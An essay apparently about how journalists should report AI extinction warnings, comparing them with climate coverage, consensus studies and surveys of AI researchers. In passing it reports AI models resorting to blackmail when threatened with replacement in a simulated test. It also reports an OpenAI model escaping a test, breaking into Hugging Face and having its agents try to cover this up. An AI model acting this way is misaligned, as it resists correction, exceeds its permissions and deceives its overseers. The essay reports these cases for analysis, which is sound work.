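Edwar Davila Montenegro, a physicist and science communicator, bases his objection on what a forecast has to show, not on anybody's motives or philosophy. His *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) starts from Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The "could" makes this a conditional warning, and he worries about what happens when other people repeat it as a date.

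A forecast needs a clearly defined event. Proof that AI can help carry out a major cyberattack, he argues, would not establish how likely AI is to bring down institutions, let alone wipe out humanity. Anyone who predicts extinction by 2030 must also show that, by then, dangerous capabilities will exist, somebody will deploy them, and they will defeat the safeguards and go on to eliminate humanity. Each step needs its own argument. Guessing a probability for each step and multiplying the guesses can mislead, because the uncertainties may be linked.

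Davila Montenegro finds that the experiments do not fill the gap. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies, and models resorted to blackmail under some conditions, such as a threat of replacement. The designers had deliberately restricted the harmless options. Such a test can reveal a dangerous mechanism, but it doesn't show how often that mechanism would operate in ordinary use. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened on real systems, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation, but they too are evidence only about the early steps of the argument, not the last one.

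Even a sceptic can misreport the timeframe of a warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign", which readers accept because of his reputation. But she also writes that he gave AI a greater than 10% chance of destroying us by 2030, a date that came from Coxon. Hubinger had said within the next decade, which runs to 2036.

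Davila Montenegro still sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks, and he thinks a credible mechanism for severe harm can justify precautions before anyone knows its precise probability. He asks editors to say in the opening paragraphs whether an alarming claim rests on a laboratory result, an expert forecast or a hypothetical scenario, and to keep words such as "could" in the headline. His objection is the hardest of the four to answer, because he can accept most of Shakeel Hashim's case for serious coverage and still deny that a prediction of extinction by a given year is a scientific finding.

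### What the critics share

These critics could not agree on a description of AI. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), whom Ball quotes with approval, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as marketing. Marx thinks extinction talk makes chatbots look far more capable than they are. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, and Torres fears that companies will build it.

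Recent events have most undermined the critics who think AI systems are weak. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, recalls a trial by the evaluation group METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. An editor who wants to include "the sceptics' view" of AI risk therefore has to choose between several views, some of which have held up much better than others.

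The critics share the view that reporting warnings of AI catastrophe without dissenters today would lend an unproven claim the authority of climate science. Davila Montenegro comes closest to saying so outright, and the others imply it when they ask why interviewers didn't push back. On this view, reporters were justified in no longer treating the cause of warming as an open question because they had decades of published evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will probably kill everyone. A reader who sees scientists issue a warning, with no dissenter in the story, may reasonably conclude that the matter is settled.

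Futrelle's headline does the same thing by calling doubters "deniers", a term familiar from climate politics for people who reject established findings. The incidents he recounts are good evidence that AI companies cannot always contain their own agents, but someone can accept all of them and still think extinction very unlikely without rejecting anything researchers have established.

If reporters need strong evidence before presenting catastrophe as the consensus, they also need it before presenting safety as the consensus. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accused *The AI Doc* of false balance in a Techdirt review, objected that the film placed Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Her comparison of credentials doesn't meet that standard, because it doesn't show that the evidence overwhelmingly favours Li.

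### Arrhenius was speculating

Climate warnings were also incomplete once. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, points out that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By her reckoning, this was about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus and 94 years before the first IPCC report. His argument was speculative, but he was right that the emissions would cause warming. An unproven warning may still be true, so Ball and Bode overreach when they treat the lack of proof as grounds for calling extinction a fantasy or "gibberish".

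Arrhenius's example is much less help to anyone who wants consensus reporting now. A newspaper that reported in 1900 that scientists agreed about global warming would have misrepresented their views, even though Arrhenius was right about carbon dioxide. The example is also selective, because it comes from the warnings that came true. Shendruk is selective in the other direction when she notes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony is a more useful comparison. He spoke two years before the IPCC published anything, and a newspaper could put his evidence on the front page without claiming that his whole field had reached a consensus.

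Cotra fears the risks from AI, but she thinks researchers will almost certainly never have evidence about them as strong as the evidence that greenhouse gases change the climate or that tobacco causes lung cancer. She also defends the slow, conservative rules of science, comparing them to the way courts throw out rumours even when the rumours are informative. She guesses that loosening those rules for policymakers would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. Yet she believes the same rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it.

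She hopes researchers can still agree on enough, soon enough, to support serious technical standards, because each new model gives them more to test. They could agree on how models behave and which safeguards fail without narrowing their dispute over the odds of extinction. Reporters could then stop balancing claims about the models' behaviour while still reporting the chance of extinction as disputed.

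## The case for borrowing the method without the verdict

Some climate journalists already divide their subject this way. *The Trouble With Climate Emergency Journalism* (Matthew Nisbet, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019) describes a chart favoured by Andrew Revkin, formerly of the *New York Times*, that gives each claim about climate change its own curve of expert opinion. The curve is narrow for the claim that more carbon dioxide means a warmer world, because experts have converged on it. It is much wider for how far warming strengthens hurricanes, how fast the seas will rise, and whether the Green New Deal, an American plan for rapid decarbonisation, would work. Revkin thinks news stories should reflect that range.

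A third position extends Revkin's approach to AI coverage. On this view, climate reporters learned how to weigh sources, and expert agreement was what they found on one question. Reporters who borrow the method choose sources with expertise in the particular claim, tell readers what those sources stand to gain, show how much experts disagree, and separate settled claims from disputed ones. A reporter using this method in 2000 would have written that climate scientists overwhelmingly blamed human activity for warming, but would report that experts were divided on any question that split them evenly.

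Much of the support for this position comes from people who accept climate science and dislike how journalists cover it.

### Hansen's paper, covered twice

In 2015 James Hansen and 16 co-authors warned that polar ice sheets were likely to melt far faster than earlier estimates, and that coastal cities from Boston to Shanghai could be under water within a few decades. They had submitted the paper to a journal that reviews papers in public over several months. Before the journal posted it, Hansen worked with a public relations firm to get it to reporters, and he told them he hoped to influence the Paris climate negotiations.

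Nisbet compares two ways journalists covered Hansen's paper on sea level rise. In the *Daily Beast*, Mark Hertsgaard called it a "blockbuster study" with vast implications, under a headline that described Hansen as a "Climate Seer". Revkin, on his *New York Times* blog, told readers that Hansen was a "climatologist-turned-campaigner". Revkin compared the paper with the material sent to journalists, which went further, calling dramatic sea level rise "likely to occur this century". He also emailed leading climatologists and published their replies, many of them critical of the paper's assumptions.

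The BBC, the *Guardian*, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* science desk chose not to cover the paper before review had begun. That was defensible for one climate paper, but AI companies publish so much without peer review that a newsroom following the same rule would miss a large part of the subject. Revkin's approach is more useful there. He reported the alarming claim and showed readers who was making it, why that week, and what other specialists thought.

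### How findings harden

Michael Brüggemann, the media researcher who co-wrote *Beyond false balance*, reviewed studies of climate reporting and concluded, in a line Nisbet quotes, that such reporting too often "simplifies science and turns context-dependent and preliminary findings into established ...". Nisbet adds that journalists commonly leave out the caveats in a single study, the differences between climate models, and the IPCC's careful wording about likelihood. Revkin objects that a study linking warming to a natural disaster gets wide coverage, while an equally good study that finds little or no link gets much less.

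Brüggemann's own data suggest one reason. *Beyond false balance* analyzed 936 articles from 2011 and 2012. The publication of a scientific study prompted 32% of the coverage, and the IPCC's special reports prompted about 1%. The second figure was bound to be low because the IPCC published only two such reports in those years. Even so, these reporters got much of their news from individual studies, where findings are least settled, and very little from the IPCC, whose job is to assess which findings are well supported.

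Scientists contribute to the problem too. Nisbet notes that they and their institutions sometimes oversell research in grant proposals and news releases, under pressure to show that public money was well spent.

### Twelve years

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The *Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe." The *Washington Post* reported that the world had "just over a decade" to get climate change under control, and *New York* magazine's headline was "UN says climate genocide is coming. It's actually worse than that." The problem with this coverage was not false balance, since all three publications were reporting the findings of the field's main assessment body.

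According to the IPCC's *Headline Statements*, warming was "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continued at the current rate. That is 12 to 34 years after 2018, and *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" figure to the start of that range.

Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, explained that the best estimates were 1°C of warming so far and a little over 0.2°C more each decade, which gives 1.5°C in about 2040. But the true figures might have been 1.2°C and 0.25°C a decade, in which case the world would warm by the remaining 0.3°C in 12 years. So 2030 was within the range of uncertainty, but it was not the most likely date. The IPCC found that the risks at 1.5°C were higher than at present and lower than at 2°C, but it did not say that catastrophe begins there. Allen (2019) writes in *Why protesters should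 be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* that the panel draws no boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons".

The report also gives 2030 as the year by which carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% from their 2010 level in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C. Some people therefore took the headline to mean that governments had 12 years to act. Allen considers that reading misleading too, because those scenarios require cuts to begin immediately and still offer only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C.

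The opening sentence of the *Guardian* (2018) article was more careful than its headline. It said there were a dozen years to keep warming to a maximum of 1.5°C, but the headline replaced that target with "catastrophe", and the headline spread. *Communications*, Pearce and Lindemer's chapter on how the IPCC presents its work, traces the claim from the *Guardian* to Extinction Rebellion, the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme. Some prominent climate scientists objected, but the IPCC never issued an official clarification.

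Maxwell Boykoff, whose counts did much to establish the charge of false balance, also criticized the 2030 deadline. In *Now or Never*, Boykoff and Pearman (2019) argued that it could produce fear and disengagement. Asayama and colleagues worry that people will stop trusting climate science if 2030 passes without an obvious disaster. That is a prediction, but some newspapers were already treating scientists' warnings as false alarms. *The Daily Mail is still promoting climate change denial*, a commentary from the London School of Economics, describes a *Mail* news story headlined "Climate calamity close to point of no return, says UN" that ran alongside an editorial headed "Climate hysteria", which complained that readers had heard such predictions many times before.

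The IPCC had stated a range, a condition and a level of confidence, but the headline left out all three. A warning that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 is much easier to misreport in this way. Reporters who copied only the confident tone of later climate coverage would repeat the mistake.

### "A statement of science, not politics"

Nisbet was writing about Covering Climate Now, a project that *Columbia Journalism Review* and *The Nation* launched in April 2019 in partnership with the *Guardian*. Its founders were Kyle Pope and Mark Hertsgaard, who had written up Hansen's paper. They told journalists to remember their "Paul Revere responsibilities", after the rider who warned American rebels that British troops were coming. Nisbet objected that the launch event left out experienced journalists and scholars who saw the problem differently, and that the founders argued for only one solution,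 the Green New Deal. He feared the project would become "an echo chamber for climate change activism".

The founders answer that stating a danger plainly is accurate reporting, whichever party dislikes it. Covering Climate Now's *Statement on the Climate Emergency* declares that the emergency is here, calls this "a statement of science, not politics", and points to thousands of scientists who had used the word. More than 30 newsrooms signed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Climate emergency statement*, but some major outlets privately declined because the phrase "climate emergency" sounded like activism.

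In *Journalists Must Rethink Our Fear of Taking Sides*, Hertsgaard and Pope (2024) say reporters should state the facts dispassionately and in context, let politicians explain themselves, and leave the public to decide. In *The World’s Newsrooms Can Learn From Bill McKibben’s Climate Journalism* (2025), they say quoting both sides on global warming was a mistake because it gave former senator James Inhofe as much credibility as the climate scientist James Hansen.

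They are right about Inhofe and Hansen, and right that a fact doesn't become partisan because a party denies it. But they extend the argument to claims on which Revkin's curve is wide. The Nation's *As 2020 Ends, It's Time for News Outlets* (2020) says science "makes clear" that warming of more than 3°C would be a death sentence for hundreds of millions of people and for civilisation as we know it. It compares saying so with saying that the coronavirus is contagious. Physics can show how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but whether civilisation would survive that warming also depends on farming, migration, war and government.

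The same thing happens in the founders' example of a politician whom journalists failed to correct. In the 2024 vice-presidential debate, J.D. Vance said that the United States should produce more fossil fuel because it does so more cleanly than other countries. Hertsgaard and Pope call this an "egregious assault on truth" and reply that scientists want fossil fuels phased out. A moderator could have done better by asking whether American production really is cleaner, and whether more of it would replace dirtier fuel or add to the total.

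### One AI story, written twice

The method is easier to judge in use. This is a conventional short item, invented but built from things people really said in September 2026:

> A researcher who quit Anthropic has warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the writer Karl Bode dismissed such talk as "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

Both quotations are accurate, and a reader learns almost nothing from them about AI. A reporter could rewrite the item like this:

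Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic this month after more than two years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, has warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". No test or accident so far shows how likely that is, so estimates of the chance of extinction are personal judgments. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which sells AI and is preparing to list its shares, puts the chance above 10% within a decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, expects superintelligence eventually but rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone. Karl Bode, a critic who argues that talk of doomsday helps technology companies exaggerate what their software can do, calls the extinction warnings "gibberish" but agrees that people might use AI to develop bioweapons or dismantle an energy grid. Nobody disputes that an OpenAI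 model escaped a test this summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents coordinated the break-in and tried to cover it up. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking.

The new version is several times longer, which is a real drawback, but it separates an event that happened from a forecast that nobody can yet check, and it shows that Bode shares some of the fears he seemed to be mocking. It mentions Anthropic's commercial interest without treating it as proof that Hubinger is wrong. It still doesn't say whether Coxon holds shares in either company, which the reporter would have to ask him. The headline would need the same care as the text, or it could undo these improvements, as the *Guardian*'s did.

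The rewrite also lacks the most useful fact, the share of qualified researchers who agree with Hubinger. Megan Imundo and colleagues found that readers of climate stories used that kind of information when they had it.

### Who picks the experts

To report that share, a journalist again has to decide who is qualified. Revkin could email leading climatologists about Hansen's paper because the behaviour of ice sheets belongs to a recognised field with its own journals and reputations. No such field exists for the question of whether AI will kill everyone. A reporter who asks only people who build AI models may find a very different distribution of views from one who asks more widely, and both could honestly say they had shown the range of expert opinion.

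The rewritten story has the same weakness. It uses Marcus as a counterweight to Hubinger, yet Marcus's main complaint is that AI researchers know nothing about war, and as a cognitive scientist he has no obvious advantage there. Someone who thinks only people with access to unreleased models can judge the danger would drop Marcus, while someone who thinks employees of AI companies can't be impartial would drop Hubinger. Neither choice follows from a rule about weighing evidence, so a reporter who borrows the method still has to decide whom to trust before reaching a verdict about AI.

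Climate coverage shows how that power can be misused. Nisbet describes activist scientists and writers who labelled experts "delayers" or "lukewarmers" for questioning worst-case scenarios or favoured policies. He thinks the labels were about "controlling who has the authority to speak on the subject". Reporters can do the same thing quietly by leaving a name off a list of people to call. It helps if they explain in the story how they chose their sources, for instance by saying that they approached everyone who had published research on a particular safeguard. Stating the rule doesn't make it a good one, but it lets readers object to it.

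The method also requires knowledge that most reporters don't have. *Shifting Roles of Science Journalists Covering Climate Change* describes a small group of specialists who know enough to criticize both deniers and climate science, and who act as sources for colleagues who cover the subject only occasionally. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute found that full-time climate correspondents were unusual in the countries it reviewed. AI also has few specialist reporters, if Shakeel Hashim's estimate is roughly right. When other reporters follow the specialists' lead, a few journalists can end up choosing the experts for everyone, and their mistakes will look like agreement across the press.

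## Whether AI experts agree enough for a consensus to be reported

Climate reporters can say how far scientists agree without picking their own experts, because several teams have counted the positions taken in published research. Nobody has made a comparable count for AI risk. Reporters covering AI have open letters and surveys of what researchers expect or worry about.

### How researchers measured the climate consensus

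The historian of science Naomi Oreskes made the first well-known count of agreement among climate papers in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She searched a database for "global climate change," read 928 abstracts published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003, and compared each with the IPCC's 2001 conclusion about the human cause of recent warming. By her reading, 75% accepted that conclusion explicitly or implicitly, 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it.

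Critics objected to the implicit cases, in which Oreskes counted a paper about the effects of warming, or ways to limit it, as accepting the human cause even if the paper never discussed that cause. The absence of dissenting papers is therefore better evidence than the 75% acceptance figure. Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist, said he had found 34 dissenting abstracts when he repeated the search, but later withdrew nearly all of them.

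John Cook and colleagues examined a much larger set of papers in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from Skeptical Science, Cook's website for rebutting climate denial, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. They judged that 3,896 endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it and 40 expressed uncertainty. The famous 97%, which people often quote as a share of scientists, is the share of papers endorsing human-caused warming among the 4,014 whose abstracts took a position.

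The 97% figure from Cook's team leaves out the 66% of abstracts that took no position. David Legates and colleagues counted only 41 abstracts, 0.3% of the full set, that explicitly blamed humans for most of the warming. But taking no position isn't the same as disagreeing, since authors seldom restate what their readers already accept. When Cook's team asked authors to rate their own papers, the share with no position fell to 36%, and 97% of the rest still endorsed human-caused warming. Legates's objection is stronger against the claim that 97% of papers blame humans for *most* of the warming, because Cook also counted papers that gave no figure for the human share.

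Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021). They drew a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Their main calculation generously counts papers that take no position as consistent with the consensus, but the share that agrees is still above 99% when those papers are excluded.

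Researchers have also surveyed scientists directly. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82% of 3,146 earth scientists saw human activity as a significant cause of changing temperatures. Among the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it, 75 did. Scientists' opinions therefore matched the literature, most closely among the specialists who knew it best.

All these studies concern one narrow claim, that people are causing the recent warming, so a reporter can't cite them as evidence of how much damage warming will do.

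### What the AI surveys asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers is already out of date. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, ran it in October 2023 and published it in January 2024. The group ran another survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* answered critics of its methods.

Other teams have asked different people different questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked thousands of researchers to name their greatest worry (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Field measured agreement with nine statements (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,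 2026). The most recent forecasts come from a standing panel that answered in May and June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

| Survey and fieldwork | Who answered | Response | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI publication venues | 15% | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
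| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 7.6% began; 4.3% were analysed | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics | About 10% | Agreement with statements about AI risk | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% called such risks overstated |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | 20% of tracked invitations | Probability of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | Mean above 10% for 18 risks |
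| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing expert panel | Not comparable | Probability that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 10% if AI advances rapidly, 2% if slowly |

An estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal forecast and a worry is an attitude, so none of these results resembles a count of findings. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. That is a view about policy rather than a finding, and a researcher could hold it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

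The results also depend heavily on definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for events that would kill 800 million people by 2030. A headline saying that experts see a one-in-ten chance of "AI catastrophe" would accurately report the first group's estimate, but most readers would imagine an event on the scale the second group considered.

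Differently worded questions can produce inconsistent results. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction from AI in general and a 10% chance of extinction because people fail to control AI, even though the second is one way the first could happen. Grace (2022), who led the survey, thought this might simply be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. Reporters shouldn't draw conclusions from the difference between those two numbers.

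According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines about the 2023 result all said, in some form, that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure was the median answer, not one the researchers had agreed on. At least half of them gave 5% or less, and the much higher mean shows that some gave far more.

RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article from the survey team, calls the 3% figure a corrective to media hype about existential risk. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first among their worries, but not how likely they think it is. Somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about losing a job next year. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. The coders also put "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety"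 and "disempowerment" in separate categories, which together with existential risk make up as much as 12% of answers.

### One sample, two outlooks

Field's results can make the same experts look united or divided, depending on which question is reported. Most agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in his abstract, 77% in his results section), but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can want researchers to think about a danger and also believe that campaigners exaggerate it. A headline that gave only one of these results could be accurate and still misrepresent the group.

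Field describes two clusters of opinion. People with one outlook see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. People with the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control on its own. The clusters are loose, because Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, so a person could easily hold some views from each.

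He also tested whether respondents knew the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. But in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

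Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be right, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, and scepticism could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who doubt a danger have little reason to read about it. Respondents also read a short passage during the survey, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

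Field's safety researchers were the most worried of his respondents, and Doran and Zimmerman's specialists were the most convinced of the earth scientists that people cause warming, but the two results are hard to compare. Field had only about ten safety researchers, and most came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study. People also often go into AI safety because they are already worried. Climate contrarians say much the same about climate scientists, but in that case anyone can check the specialists' opinion against decades of published measurements.

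### Who answered

The surveys in the table sampled different kinds of experts. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from its six venues. O'Donovan's team used a broader archive of preprints, so its sample includes social scientists who study AI. Saeri and colleagues sought people with at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

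Self-selection can outweigh every other influence on a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the organisers asked people who had come to hear about AI risk a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers.

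AI Impacts has a good defence against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in its survey. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, participants were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is fairly convincing evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it also weakens the result as expert testimony, because respondents who have given the subject little or no thought are not experts in it.

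O'Donovan's team takes that objection further and says researchers have no special knowledge of the future, so asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that governments have to make guesses anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Both can be right, since a government can find a guess useful even if it isn't a scientific finding.

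Academic researchers as a group are not especially fearful. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments. The experts consistently saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched its risks. That survey ran in the summer of 2024, and AI has changed so much since then that a reporter should give the date along with the figure.

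### Why signatures are weak evidence

The Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. This makes the statement poor evidence of consensus, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 90% could both agree that reducing it should be a global priority.

A letter also doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it. Nobody knows how many read the statement and declined to sign, or never saw it, and there was nowhere to sign for the opposite view. The signatories included public figures as well as AI experts. Climate politics shows how a long list of signatures can mislead. More than 31,000 Americans with science-related degrees signed the Global Warming Petition Project, which denied that there was convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would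 cause a climate catastrophe, but few of them were climate scientists.

Advocates still cite open letters as if they measured how many experts agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the 2023 statement, Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, and a survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. The other 62% put the chance below 10%.

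The statement shows that many accomplished people in AI take the risk of extinction seriously, which refutes the claim that only cranks and novelists worry about it.

### Four claims, four levels of agreement

"AI risk" bundles together claims that researchers accept to very different degrees, so asking whether they agree about it has no single answer.

Experts agree most that people already use AI to do harm. Saeri and colleagues list deepfake fraud and privacy violations among the daily harms. They first set the threshold for a financial catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. Malicious use and misuse were the two most common worries in O'Donovan's survey, and even critics of extinction talk such as Karl Bode accept that the danger is real. A reporter can state that misuse is happening without quoting someone who denies it.

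Experts probably agree almost as widely that present safeguards are unreliable, but surveys have hardly measured this. The evidence comes from tests, from incidents such as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, and from official assessments. The closest question in Field's survey was whether we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and only 35% agreed that we can. It's an imperfect guide because it's partly about future systems. Still, a safeguard either stops a given attack or doesn't, so researchers could count published results on safeguards much as Oreskes counted abstracts.

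The disagreement becomes serious over loss of control. In Field's sample, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Some people with other kinds of expertise share the fear. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the people behind the survey describes "a sizable minority" who feared that humans would lose control of the future.

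Two experts may both call losing control of AI a serious possibility even if one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 50%. After three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts in the Delphi study still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and misalignment was among the subjects that divided them most. A reporter can say that most researchers surveyed want their colleagues to take catastrophic risks seriously, but none of these surveys supports saying that they agree control is likely to fail.

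No broad survey supports the claim that AI will probably cause human extinction. At least half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance at 5% or less. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a threshold far short of extinction, even if by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Some individuals are much more pessimistic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, but also quotes Yann LeCun calling such a disaster much less likely than nuclear war. It adds that some people who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

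Most researchers surveyed think extinction is unlikely, which is the closest they come to agreement. They do not agree that the risk is negligible, so a newspaper that presented a median estimate of 5% as reassuring would mislead its readers.

### What would settle it

A better survey would ask about each of these claims separately, and each question would define the event and give a date. It would draw its sample at random from a published list and include specialists in disease, weapons and infrastructure as well as machine learning. Results for each speciality would show whether agreement extends beyond people who chose to work on AI safety. The organisers would need to follow up with people who didn't reply and repeat the survey every year.

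Researchers should also define consensus beforehand. The Delphi team did this for some of its questions, requiring 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. By that test, its experts often agreed about who is most vulnerable to AI risks, and they agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility for addressing those risks.

More discussion alone may not resolve the disagreement about catastrophe. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 project, 22 people in two groups spent weeks examining why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much. They expected that answering the most promising short-term question they identified would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.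 The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with estimates of 40% and 30%.

Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes count. The Forecasting Research Institute's results are consistent with this, since its experts thought a catastrophe this century was five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. Everyone can observe the pace of progress, so this part of the disagreement should shrink over time. How well people can control very capable systems is harder to observe, and a survey can't settle that question.

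Even if 95% of researchers expected humans to lose control of AI, their agreement would be a shared forecast until published evidence supported it. For a narrower claim, such as that a particular kind of model regularly gets around a particular kind of safeguard, reporters could stop quoting an opponent once independent teams had published tests showing it and specialists outside AI safety had accepted the results.

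## Whether AI has an equivalent of the IPCC

Few reporters can judge for themselves whether independent teams have confirmed a result. On climate, they leave that judgment to the IPCC. In September 2024, UN advisers proposed a group of AI scientists modelled on the IPCC. *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (The Star, 2024) called the IPCC's reports "the last word" on climate change. Two bodies now assess AI in a roughly similar way: the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), which he co-chairs. Both work much faster than the IPCC, and neither needs governments to agree to its text.

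### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, which begin an assessment by agreeing on its outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's Bureau, which the governments elect, selects the authors. The authors read published research rather than doing new experiments for the report, decide how well it supports each conclusion, and state their confidence in a fixed vocabulary.

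Outside experts comment on the authors' first draft. The authors revise it and send a second draft to experts and governments, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that most people read. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the authors address every comment, and the IPCC later publishes a written response to each comment on these two drafts. Governments comment once more on the final draft of the summary.

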